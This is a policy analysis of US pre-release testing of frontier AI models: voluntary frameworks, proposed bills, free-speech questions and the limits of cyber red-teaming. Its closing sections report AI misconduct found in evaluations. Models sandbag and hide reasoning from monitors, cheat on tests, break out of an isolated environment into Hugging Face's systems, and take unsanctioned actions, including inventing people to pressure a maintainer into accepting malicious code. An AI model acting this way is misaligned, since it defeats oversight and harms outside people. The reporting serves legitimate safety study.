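The administration has called the framework voluntary throughout. Ball did not accept that even when Trump signed the order. After the June episodes, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the framework amounted to "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". His main objection was that nobody knew the requirements for a licence, including, he suspected, the administration. His position is compatible with his earlier legal argument, since a government can run something like a licensing system without legal authority for one.

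Adam Conner, a vice president at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest version of the case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps add up to one because, after the Anthropic suspension, every developer could see what might follow if it refused a request. He also worries about favouritism. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Conner points out that under secret rules an administration could name its own party's national committee a trusted partner and leave out the other party's. He offers no evidence that anyone has tried this.

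Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give the government a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

He has stronger evidence of pressure than of licensing. He takes the "green light" for GPT-5.6 as formalising a practice of government approval, but the phrase comes from a news report, and two cases in one month are weak evidence for a claim about every future release. Licensing systems also usually have published criteria, reasoned decisions and a way to appeal. Developers in June had none of these, so they had less protection than a licence applicant normally gets. The looser term "shadow AI policy", which Axios' *AI+ Government* used for the administration's case-by-case interventions, fits the record better.

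Developers' cooperation does not prove that they were coerced, either. Just Security notes that companies often accept voluntary regulation for self-interested reasons. Anthropic had chosen in April not to make Mythos Preview generally available, and the leading developers were already letting CAISI test their models. Ball and Frazier had suggested that developers might agree to a short review to avoid being blamed if a model they released untested led to a wave of attacks, although they called this the biggest "if" in their proposal.

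GPT-5.6 is the most telling case because OpenAI said publicly that it would have preferred to launch without restrictions, but it complied with the request. Two weeks earlier, a competitor had lost its best models overnight. No leading developer seems to have refused such a request, so nobody knows whether there would be a penalty or what it would be. A company with a new model and impatient customers has little reason to risk one by refusing.

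### The September accord

On 29 September the administration added a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed after a meeting with Trump. Its four points centre on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that such commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including companies that never signed. For example, a court weighing a negligence claim might ask why a developer had no outside auditor when its main competitors did.

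The signatories got their first deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. CNA (2026) reported the White House's account of what they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By then it is also to announce a process for checking, among other things, that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

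The accord remains nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) noted, and the White House announced no penalty for companies that miss a deadline. The auditors will work for the developers that hire them. None of the December deadlines covers government testing before release or early access for operators, so the unpublished August framework is still the only federal arrangement for either.

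## What do the proposals for a mandate say?

Members of both parties in Congress have drafted legislation that would replace this voluntary arrangement with legal duties. Senator Warner's bill, S.5061, would send new models to the NSA. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department test them. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, prefer licensed private auditors. They released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, in June and a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for compulsory vetting with a power to block unsafe models.

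| Proposal | Who tests | When | Power to block release | Access for operators | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's bill | NSA and the users of its test-bed | NSA gets the model at least 21 days before release | None | Through the NSA's test-bed, before release | At least $100,000 a day | Introduced July 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Before deployment | Only against developers that refuse to take part | None | At least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025, in committee |
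| Great American AI Act draft | Developers, checked by licensed auditors | Audits twice a year | No release decision required | None, but maintainers of critical open-source software get access | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, checked by outside auditors | Report by release; the largest developers assessed at least every six months | Commerce secretary, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Introduced July 2026 |
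| Third Way | CAISI or licensed auditors | Before release and afterwards | Yes | First, in a tiered release | None specified | Memo, August 2026 |

Of these five, only Warner's bill sets out how operators would use a model before its release. Third Way supports early access but does not explain how it would work. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill of November is the strictest in Congress on release itself because of its approval rule.

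### The NSA's 21 days

Warner's bill would require developers to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a model's weights and to the configuration files and software needed to run it. With these, the NSA could run the model itself, without the developer's filters and monitoring. "Access" could mean either that the agency gets its own copy or that it has to work on the developer's premises.

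*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes this as a "mandatory secure testing environment", but the text is milder. It requires the developer to make the model available but does not require the NSA to test it. King & Spalding points out that the developer needs no approval and does not have to fix anything the tests reveal. The firm also found no procedure for resolving disputes over the results.

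The NSA would give the developer voluntary guidance on threats to the model itself and on ways foreign actors could use the model to hack infrastructure, develop weapons or carry out surveillance. The listed topics do not include misuse by domestic criminals, although a ransomware gang inside the country can also shut down a hospital.

The penalty clause is harder to follow. A developer breaks the law by releasing a model without giving the NSA access in time, but the fine is charged for each day the model is available without the NSA's guidance. A developer that gave access late might therefore continue to be fined until the NSA issued guidance, which the developer would be free to ignore. A developer that gave access on time would owe nothing, even if the NSA never issued guidance.

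Before going to court, the Attorney General would have to give the developer seven days to comply by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. A company that runs its model on its own computers can do both, but one that has published its model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, so it probably could not comply.

The 21-day duty would apply as soon as the bill became law, because the bill sets no later start date. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, made up of government appointees and outside experts, would devise the tests to determine which capabilities bring a model under the law. The Commerce Department would have 90 days to set up the board, but the board would have no deadline for finishing the tests. Until they were ready, developers would have to judge for themselves whether someone could modify their model to perform dangerously well.

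Developers would also have to list each frontier model, before release, in a registry kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. King & Spalding calls it a public registry, but the bill's wording, "a registry of frontier models that are available to the public", could also mean a list, readable only by officials, of publicly available models. Developers could contest the need to register. The daily fine applies only to the 21-day duty, so the bill sets no specific penalty for failing to register.

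### What operators would get from the NSA

Warner's bill would create the operators' test-bed by amending the 2024 intelligence law that governs the NSA's AI centre. The bill sets no deadline for opening the test-bed and does not guarantee operators a minimum time in it. If a model arrived on the last permitted day and the NSA spent two weeks preparing it, operators would have one week.

Warner's bill uses the definition of critical infrastructure from the USA Patriot Act of 2001. It covers physical and virtual systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on the country's security, economy, or public health and safety. The definition lists no sectors and sets no minimum size. It applies to systems rather than organisations, and the bill does not explain what makes a company the operator of such a system.

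The definition's position in the bill causes a further problem. It applies only "in this section", but the term appears there only in the test-bed provisions, which the bill would insert into the 2024 law. Read literally, the definition would not apply to those provisions once they were in that law. A court would probably apply it anyway, since the drafters' intention is plain, but a small utility with a doubtful claim would have one more point to argue.

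Another clause directs the NSA to build the test-bed, as far as possible, using resources provided under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which was revoked 18 months before Warner introduced the bill.

An operator in the test-bed would learn what its own tests found. The bill does not require the NSA to pass on flaws it finds using the model, and the NSA has a reason to keep some of them secret, because it also breaks into foreign systems. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, an interagency procedure, governs whether the government tells a vendor about a flaw or keeps it for intelligence use. Warner's bill would have the Director of National Intelligence report within 90 days on how many software flaws AI systems are finding and whether faster discovery by outside attackers changes the case for disclosure. The bill leaves the second question for the agencies to answer.

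### The minimum fine against a day's revenue

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. The minimum fine of $100,000 a day is 0.18% of that, and a full year of minimum fines would total $36.5 million.

The company would compare the fine with what it could earn by releasing early. If launching three weeks sooner raised its revenue by 0.2% over those weeks, it would take in about $110,000 more each day, slightly more than the fine. The break-even point is somewhat higher because running the model also costs money, but a successful new model could easily exceed it.

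The same $100,000 is about 7% of a day's revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. A flat minimum is therefore a heavier burden for smaller companies. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could fine a large company much more. Having to withdraw a model that customers have started to use might also cost the company more than the fine.

The other bills set larger penalties. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's minimum of $1 million a day would be 1.8% of the larger company's daily revenue. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $10 million a day, for defying an emergency order, would be 18%.

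### Compulsory tests at the Energy Department

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to mandatory government testing. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a programme that tests the most powerful systems for dangerous behaviour. PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* says developers would have to take part and hand over materials on request, which could include code, weights and training data. A developer that refused could not lawfully deploy its system.

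The programme is meant to protect more than computer networks. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, lists civil liberties and labour protections among the programme's aims, alongside national security. The department would also send Congress a yearly recommendation on how the federal government should oversee advanced AI.

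Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) observes that the bill gives the department no actual power to regulate developers. The *Review* still calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme, because developers would have to supply information or pay a penalty, and expects it to grow into active regulation. The label is fair, because a company facing a penalty of $1 million a day for withholding its weights is regulated in any ordinary sense, even if no official can reject its model. The prediction is harder to assess, since Congress would have to grant the further powers.

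The programme would give operators no direct benefit. Even if a test showed that a model could break into the software that runs a power station, the bill gives the power company no way to get access to that model. The Senate has not acted on the bill since sending it to committee the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter.

### Auditors in place of government testers

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act builds on the state laws. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they did. The bill goes beyond California's law by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The department could use these requirements to rule out a framework that promised only a token test of a model's hacking ability.

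A second check would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", a private firm licensed by Commerce, to assess whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. Unlike an Illinois auditor, the assessor would have to report promises that were too weak. The developer would then have 14 days to propose a fix, and the assessor would give an opinion on whether it was adequate. Such a law would address much of Americans for Responsible Innovation's criticism of California's law.

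Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The duty to hire an assessor would begin at least a year after Commerce licenses the first firm with room for a client.

The bill does not require red-teaming. The word appears only in the section that overrides state law, which would limit how states regulate the disclosure of red-teaming and other test results. Whether anyone red-teams a model before release would depend on the Commerce Department's regulations, the developer's framework and the methods the assessor proposes. The June draft is no stricter. Its government testing programme would prioritise autonomous hacking and threats to critical infrastructure, but developers would choose whether to submit their models.

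For infrastructure, the FRONTIER Act's most useful change from the draft is adding "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons for which a model's help can count as a catastrophic risk. This would largely close the gap for human-directed attacks that the draft shares with California's law, although the harm must still reach California's thresholds and the model's help must not be publicly available elsewhere.

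The bill would also make it easier, but not mandatory, for developers to give operators early access. California and New York may require a developer to publish a risk summary on the day a utility first uses a model. The bill would let the developer postpone publication while it shares the model confidentially for security reasons, provided it sends the summary to Commerce.

Sexton objects that no auditor or official would have to decide whether a model should be released. An assessor that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model, even during development. Sexton considers this process slow and open to political pressure, since a cabinet member makes the final decision.

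The bill addresses political pressure in a way that his memo does not discuss. It would make emergency orders the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Final orders would need written reasons, would lapse after 90 days unless renewed, and could be challenged in court. These rules might have changed the June dispute over Fable 5, though officials could have argued that they were acting on some other ground.

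The override of state law is the most contested part of the House approach. Cybersecurity Dive reported that safety advocates, labour groups and some Democrats attacked the version in the June draft, while some Republicans said regulation could harm innovation. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. It is unclear whether the word "new" means that the laws California, New York and Illinois have already passed would remain in force. A state law that gave hospitals early access to models for defence might survive, because it would not fit neatly into any of the three areas.

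### Access for open-source maintainers

The June draft includes a duty to share models, but not with operators. Volunteers or small organisations often maintain open-source software, which is code that anyone can read, use and change. Commercial products contain a great deal of it, so a flaw in one widely used package can end up in both a hospital's scheduling system and a water company's control software. A fix by the maintainer can reach both through their vendors.

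Under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to give eligible maintainers access to their frontier models for cybersecurity purposes, but could impose reasonable controls on that access. CISA would decide which models the duty covered. A model would only need to have "cybersecurity or software engineering capabilities", which almost every current frontier model has. CISA could also give maintainers grants for patching and security audits.

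To qualify, a maintainer would have to look after a widely used package that CISA considers critical, and show both a need for help and the capacity to use it. The maintainer would also have to be based in the United States, which is an odd restriction because software crosses borders freely. The lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool built into many kinds of devices, lives in Sweden and could not apply in his own name, although excluding him would not make American hospitals any safer.

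Cybersecurity Dive wrote that the provision could significantly improve open-source security and that maintainers were already struggling with a flood of AI-generated bug reports. A model that finds more flaws could add to that burden unless it also helps sort and fix them, so the grants may matter as much as the access.

The access section does not specify when access must begin. A developer could therefore comply by giving maintainers access a day after releasing a model to everyone, which would give defenders no head start. The section also has no penalty of its own, and the draft's fine of up to $1 million a day is in the transparency section. Obernolte and Trahan dropped the provision from the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later.

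In its provisions on operators, the draft would extend until 2035 a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. It would also have the Department of Homeland Security reach out to small and rural operators that have no security staff. A rural utility might hear about an attack sooner as a result, but the draft would not give it a right of access to the model that found the flaw.

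### Proposals from outside Congress

Sexton compares frontier models with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which the government vets before the public can use them. He also argues that the administration already decides which models can be released, but without rules. He says the Fable 5 directive came after another company found the jailbreak and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. He asks whether a tip about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, would have had the same result.

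Sexton proposes a compulsory judgement on whether each model is safe to release, but does not choose between CAISI and licensed private auditors to make it. Using CAISI would be simple and would give the tester easier access to classified information. He concedes that a government agency might take years over a product that developers update every few months, and that a future White House could abuse the power. Private auditors might be faster and more independent of politics, but the developers would be paying them.

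A rule that keeps failed models off the market gives somebody a veto over them. Sexton writes that the aim is not to give the government a standing veto, and he would limit the power by making each decision temporary and, where possible, reversible.

The memo's only support for operators is one line in a list of principles, which says that release should proceed in tiers, with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure getting access first. It does not specify how long the first tier would last, who would count as trusted, or whether defenders would get the model or only its findings. It is less developed in these respects than Warner's test-bed.

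Anthropic's draft bill and the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology commented on focus on testing. King & Spalding reports that leading AI companies have also proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed that model with them.

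### Would a mandate violate free speech?

The First Amendment limits laws that stop people from speaking and laws that make them speak. A developer could argue that a mandate does both, because having to wait before releasing a model restrains publication and having to publish a risk report compels speech.

The prior-restraint argument depends on whether a model is speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court struck down export licensing for encryption source code as a prior restraint, though the court later withdrew the opinion. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights are a harder case because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or explanation. The Supreme Court has not ruled on them. A developer of open-weight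 models would have the stronger claim because it publishes the weights, while other companies sell the use of a service.

The government's best reply comes from *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A law aimed at a model's ability to break into a water plant, regardless of any opinions in its output, is similar. The government would then have to show that the law serves an important interest and does not burden much more speech than it needs to.

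A further defence of Warner's bill is that no official can refuse a release, and the developer may release the model once the 21 days are over. Courts distrust licensing because an official can say no or never answer. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that film censors must act quickly and that their decisions must be open to prompt court review.

The objection is more serious for proposals that require approval, such as the Gottheimer–Lawler bill and Third Way's plan. A weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that a provisional emergency order could keep a model off the market for up to 45 days, and courts generally could not review it until the secretary issued a final order. The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but a developer challenging a particular order might have to wait.

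Compelled reports raise a different problem, because courts limit what the government can make companies disclose. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let a state require factual and uncontroversial disclosures in advertising. Two 2024 rulings from the federal appeals court for the western states suggest limits to that permission. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it held that California probably could not make companies assess, for the state, how their online services might expose children to harmful content.

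Both laws required companies to give opinions about contested speech. A count of the test networks that a model broke into is much closer to a plain fact, but a developer's view that the remaining risk is acceptable is less so. The FRONTIER Act's reports are therefore more open to this objection than Warner's bill. Apart from registration, Warner's bill would require developers to hand over files, not make statements. Developers could separately object that those files may be their most valuable trade secrets.

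### Testing as a condition of federal contracts

The government could avoid much of this dispute by requiring AI labs to pass a safety review before they can win federal contracts, as a proposal reported by CNA suggests. A company that disliked the review could decline to sell to the government.

Another bill in Warner's July package, the SAFE AI Act, already uses this method against a different danger. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner, the bill would have NIST lead a testing process for AI models and bar federal agencies from buying any system capable of generating child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Congress could write a similar rule for hacking, but it would need a different test, because an agency's security staff may want to buy a model that finds software flaws. The rule would have to depend on whether the developer had tested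 the model and controlled access to it. States could set such conditions for their own purchases even if the FRONTIER Act passed, because that bill exempts state procurement from its override of state law.

Purchasing rules have constitutional limits too. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may not use funding conditions to control speech outside the programme it is paying for. A requirement to test the model that an agency buys is therefore legally safer than a requirement to test every model the company makes. A contract rule also would not bind a developer that sells nothing to the government, such as a foreign company that publishes its model weights for anyone to download.

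## What can cyber red-teaming show?

Proposals for mandatory testing assume that testers can find out within a few weeks how dangerous a model is. Testers can often show that a model can carry out a certain kind of attack, but measuring how often it would succeed is much harder, and a model that fails to carry out an attack in a test may still be dangerous. Testing itself also became dangerous in the summer of 2026, when models under evaluation targeted real organisations.

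### Kinds of test

Question sets are the simplest method. Testers ask a model hundreds of questions about hacking, and a program marks the answers. A high score shows knowledge, but a model that can explain an attack may be unable to carry it out.

In a capture-the-flag task, the model must break into a deliberately weakened system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. UK AISI uses 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They test skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and that a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

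A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines. The model has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence, as a real intruder would, and an early mistake can block all the later steps.

Testers can also give a model real software and have it look for flaws that nobody planted, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath, and that it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. These results are strong evidence of capability because the targets were not built for the test. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability, since the model may have looked in the wrong place.

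Finally, testers can attack a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and a harder test in which automated attackers adapt to the model's answers. If an attacker gets 50 attempts in the harder test, the model passes only if it withstands all 50.

Repeated attempts can defeat even very good defences. In a separate test, OpenAI hid malicious instructions in material that Astra was reading, and the model withstood 99.79% of these attacks. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 330 of them would have an even chance of getting at least one through. The finished product also has filters around the model, which should make attacks harder, but OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without them. Filters can fail too. In February 2026 AISI described an automated method of producing jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems.

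A legal duty to "red-team" a model could mean any of these tests. A regulator deciding whether a model is fit for general release would need to know what it can do with the filters off and how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

None of these tests covers the developer's security, such as whether an outsider could steal the model's weights. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about traditional ones. The AI teams had not reported scanning for weaknesses in the surrounding computer systems, and no traditional team had reported exploiting an AI component. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose that the government organise both kinds of exercise. Teams from the intelligence agencies would attack developers' infrastructure, and private security companies would try to corrupt the models. Senator Warner's bill would give the NSA access to a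 model, but not to the developer's network.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts without passwords and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the model must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. The route has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps fall into nine milestones, so testers can see how far a failed run got.

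In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI then received a later checkpoint, a version of the model saved after more training or adjustment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

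AISI's test network lacks the active defenders and defensive software that a real intruder would face, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The exercise also begins after the intruder has gained a foothold. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended network.

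This omission could matter a great deal. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on access to frontier AI. A bank with staff watching its network might stop a model that would have completed all 32 steps in the simulation. AISI's test conditions were closer to those at a small water utility with nobody watching its network.

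AISI's other range is more directly relevant to infrastructure. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in seven steps according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The later checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts, so a utility reassured by the April result would have had to reconsider in May.

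### Results for Astra and Kimi K3

Most of the detailed published results for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, Astra got full marks. OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated because these flaws could have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws, both of which OpenAI says it is reporting to the maintainers.

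OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its own safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security firm Irregular, is more reserved. It says the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The two assessments may apply different standards of hardening. On Irregular's individual challenges, Astra scored 100% in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws. It scored 52% in evasion, which in computer security normally means avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If that result holds elsewhere, monitoring remains a useful defence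 against a model that is very good at breaking in.

In July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished it six or seven times. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and did not achieve the most serious outcome, running its own code, on any of the 41 flaws. The best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, achieved it on about 20.

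The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so ordinary customers would not have got the same performance. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks.

### How much ten runs can prove

Suppose a model has a fixed chance *p* of finishing the range on each run, and that the runs are independent. The exact 95% interval contains the values of *p* that are reasonably compatible with the result. After three successes in ten runs, its lower end is the value at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

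1 − [(1 − *p*)^10 + 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9 + 45*p*²(1 − *p*)^8] = 0.025

The solution, about 6.7%, is the lower end of the range. The upper end, where three or fewer successes would occur 2.5% of the time, is about 65%. Mythos Preview's true success rate in April could therefore have been anywhere from about one in fifteen to nearly two in three.

| Model | Completed runs of The Last Ones | Exact 95% interval |
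|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

Even the apparent doubling in successes between the two versions of Mythos Preview is uncertain. If both were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty runs, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. Stronger evidence of improvement is that the later version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

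The exact success rate matters less when an attacker can keep trying. At the lowest rate in the interval, a model would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Real defenders might notice the failed attempts, but in an undefended network nothing would stop the attacker from trying again. A single success is therefore enough to show that a danger exists.

Ten failures prove much less, because the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate after zero successes in ten runs extends from 0% to 31%. A model that failed every time might still succeed almost one time in three, so an official who cleared it on that basis would be taking a considerable risk.

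The success rate also matters if a law's coverage depends on how well a model performs, as it would under Warner's bill. Measuring a rate near 30% to within ten percentage points takes about 80 runs. The NCSC estimated that one full attempt at a simulated company attack costs about £65. At that price, 80 runs would cost about £5,200, though longer runs on newer models could cost far more.

### Tools, computing power and a deadline

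A model's score also depends on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it may read and write during an attempt. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for its short tasks, so that it can compare models over time, and up to 100 million for a range. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the larger limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's short suite every time under the smaller limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed that limit.

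AISI deliberately uses simple software to connect the model to its tools, and better software could raise the scores further. An attacker with more money or patience might therefore get more out of a model than the testers did. But the tests have no defenders, which makes the model look more dangerous than it would be in a guarded network. Nobody has published a reliable way to weigh these two errors against each other.

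Standard tests fit within both the 21 days in Warner's bill and the 30-day maximum in the June order. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the British and American testers published their preliminary assessment a week later, using only the range and one benchmark.

Other work takes longer. When a model solves nearly every task, someone has to write harder ones. OpenAI retired two of its own cyber tests before releasing Astra because they had become too easy for its models. Human experts also have to confirm any flaw that a model reports in real software. If testers defeat the safeguards, the developer needs time to fix them and the testers need time to check the fixes.

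A short testing window also covers the model at only one point in time. After a one-off test in April, the second version of Mythos Preview would have gone untested unless the law required a new test after each significant update. The August framework's preference for near-final versions addresses only part of this problem.

Rapid progress makes old results even less useful. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, with length measured by how long a task takes a human expert. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend. AISI cautions that its estimates for the newest models are very uncertain because only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more.

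Sceptics question how much these scores tell us about real attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark as a forecast, but it is weaker evidence that the capability is harmless, because safeguards may have prevented attacks and criminals may have needed time to adapt.

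### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises that it is being tested could deliberately do badly (sandbagging), and testers would then underestimate its abilities. It could also behave more cautiously than it would in ordinary use, or cheat and get a score it did not earn.

Models can already find out a good deal about who is testing them. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent, a model that can act on its own using software tools, in one of its sealed test environments. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of the human operators.

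AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol was the most likely to search the internet for solutions. Another model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test infrastructure. AISI had set up that task wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. AISI said the attempt might have worked against weaker security. Testers can catch some cheating by reading the record of each run, but this takes time.

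Sandbagging is harder to catch. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so undetected, even by monitors built to look for sandbagging. Astra also has far more control than earlier models over its chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers and that monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI told models how to write these notes, for example by avoiding certain words. In notes of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 61% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16% and GPT-5.5 2%.

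OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. It also found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning on a task that requires a lot of it. Still, an official who relies on a low score has to assume the model was trying. A high score is harder to fake once testers have ruled out cheating, so a model's awareness of being tested weakens the case for clearing it more than the case for restricting it.

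### Tests that reached real systems

The most serious known incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards in a test environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Decoder reports that the models were trying to get the solution to a benchmark.

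Many news reports said the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski reject this account because it shifts responsibility away from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment. In their view, the models pursued the goal they had been given, and nobody had reliably enforced its limits. The models did choose how to pursue that goal, but isolation and monitoring are what humans can most directly fix to prevent another incident.

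OpenAI has since tightened isolation, encrypted its saved models and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Automated monitors now watch Astra's tool use in training and evaluation and can alert staff to stop a run. New models must also pass behavioural tests before employees may use them.

UK AISI also had an incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models made 122 attempts at a simulated network attack. In ten of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

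In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs and crossed the line in nine of them, about one in five. This is not a general rate, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

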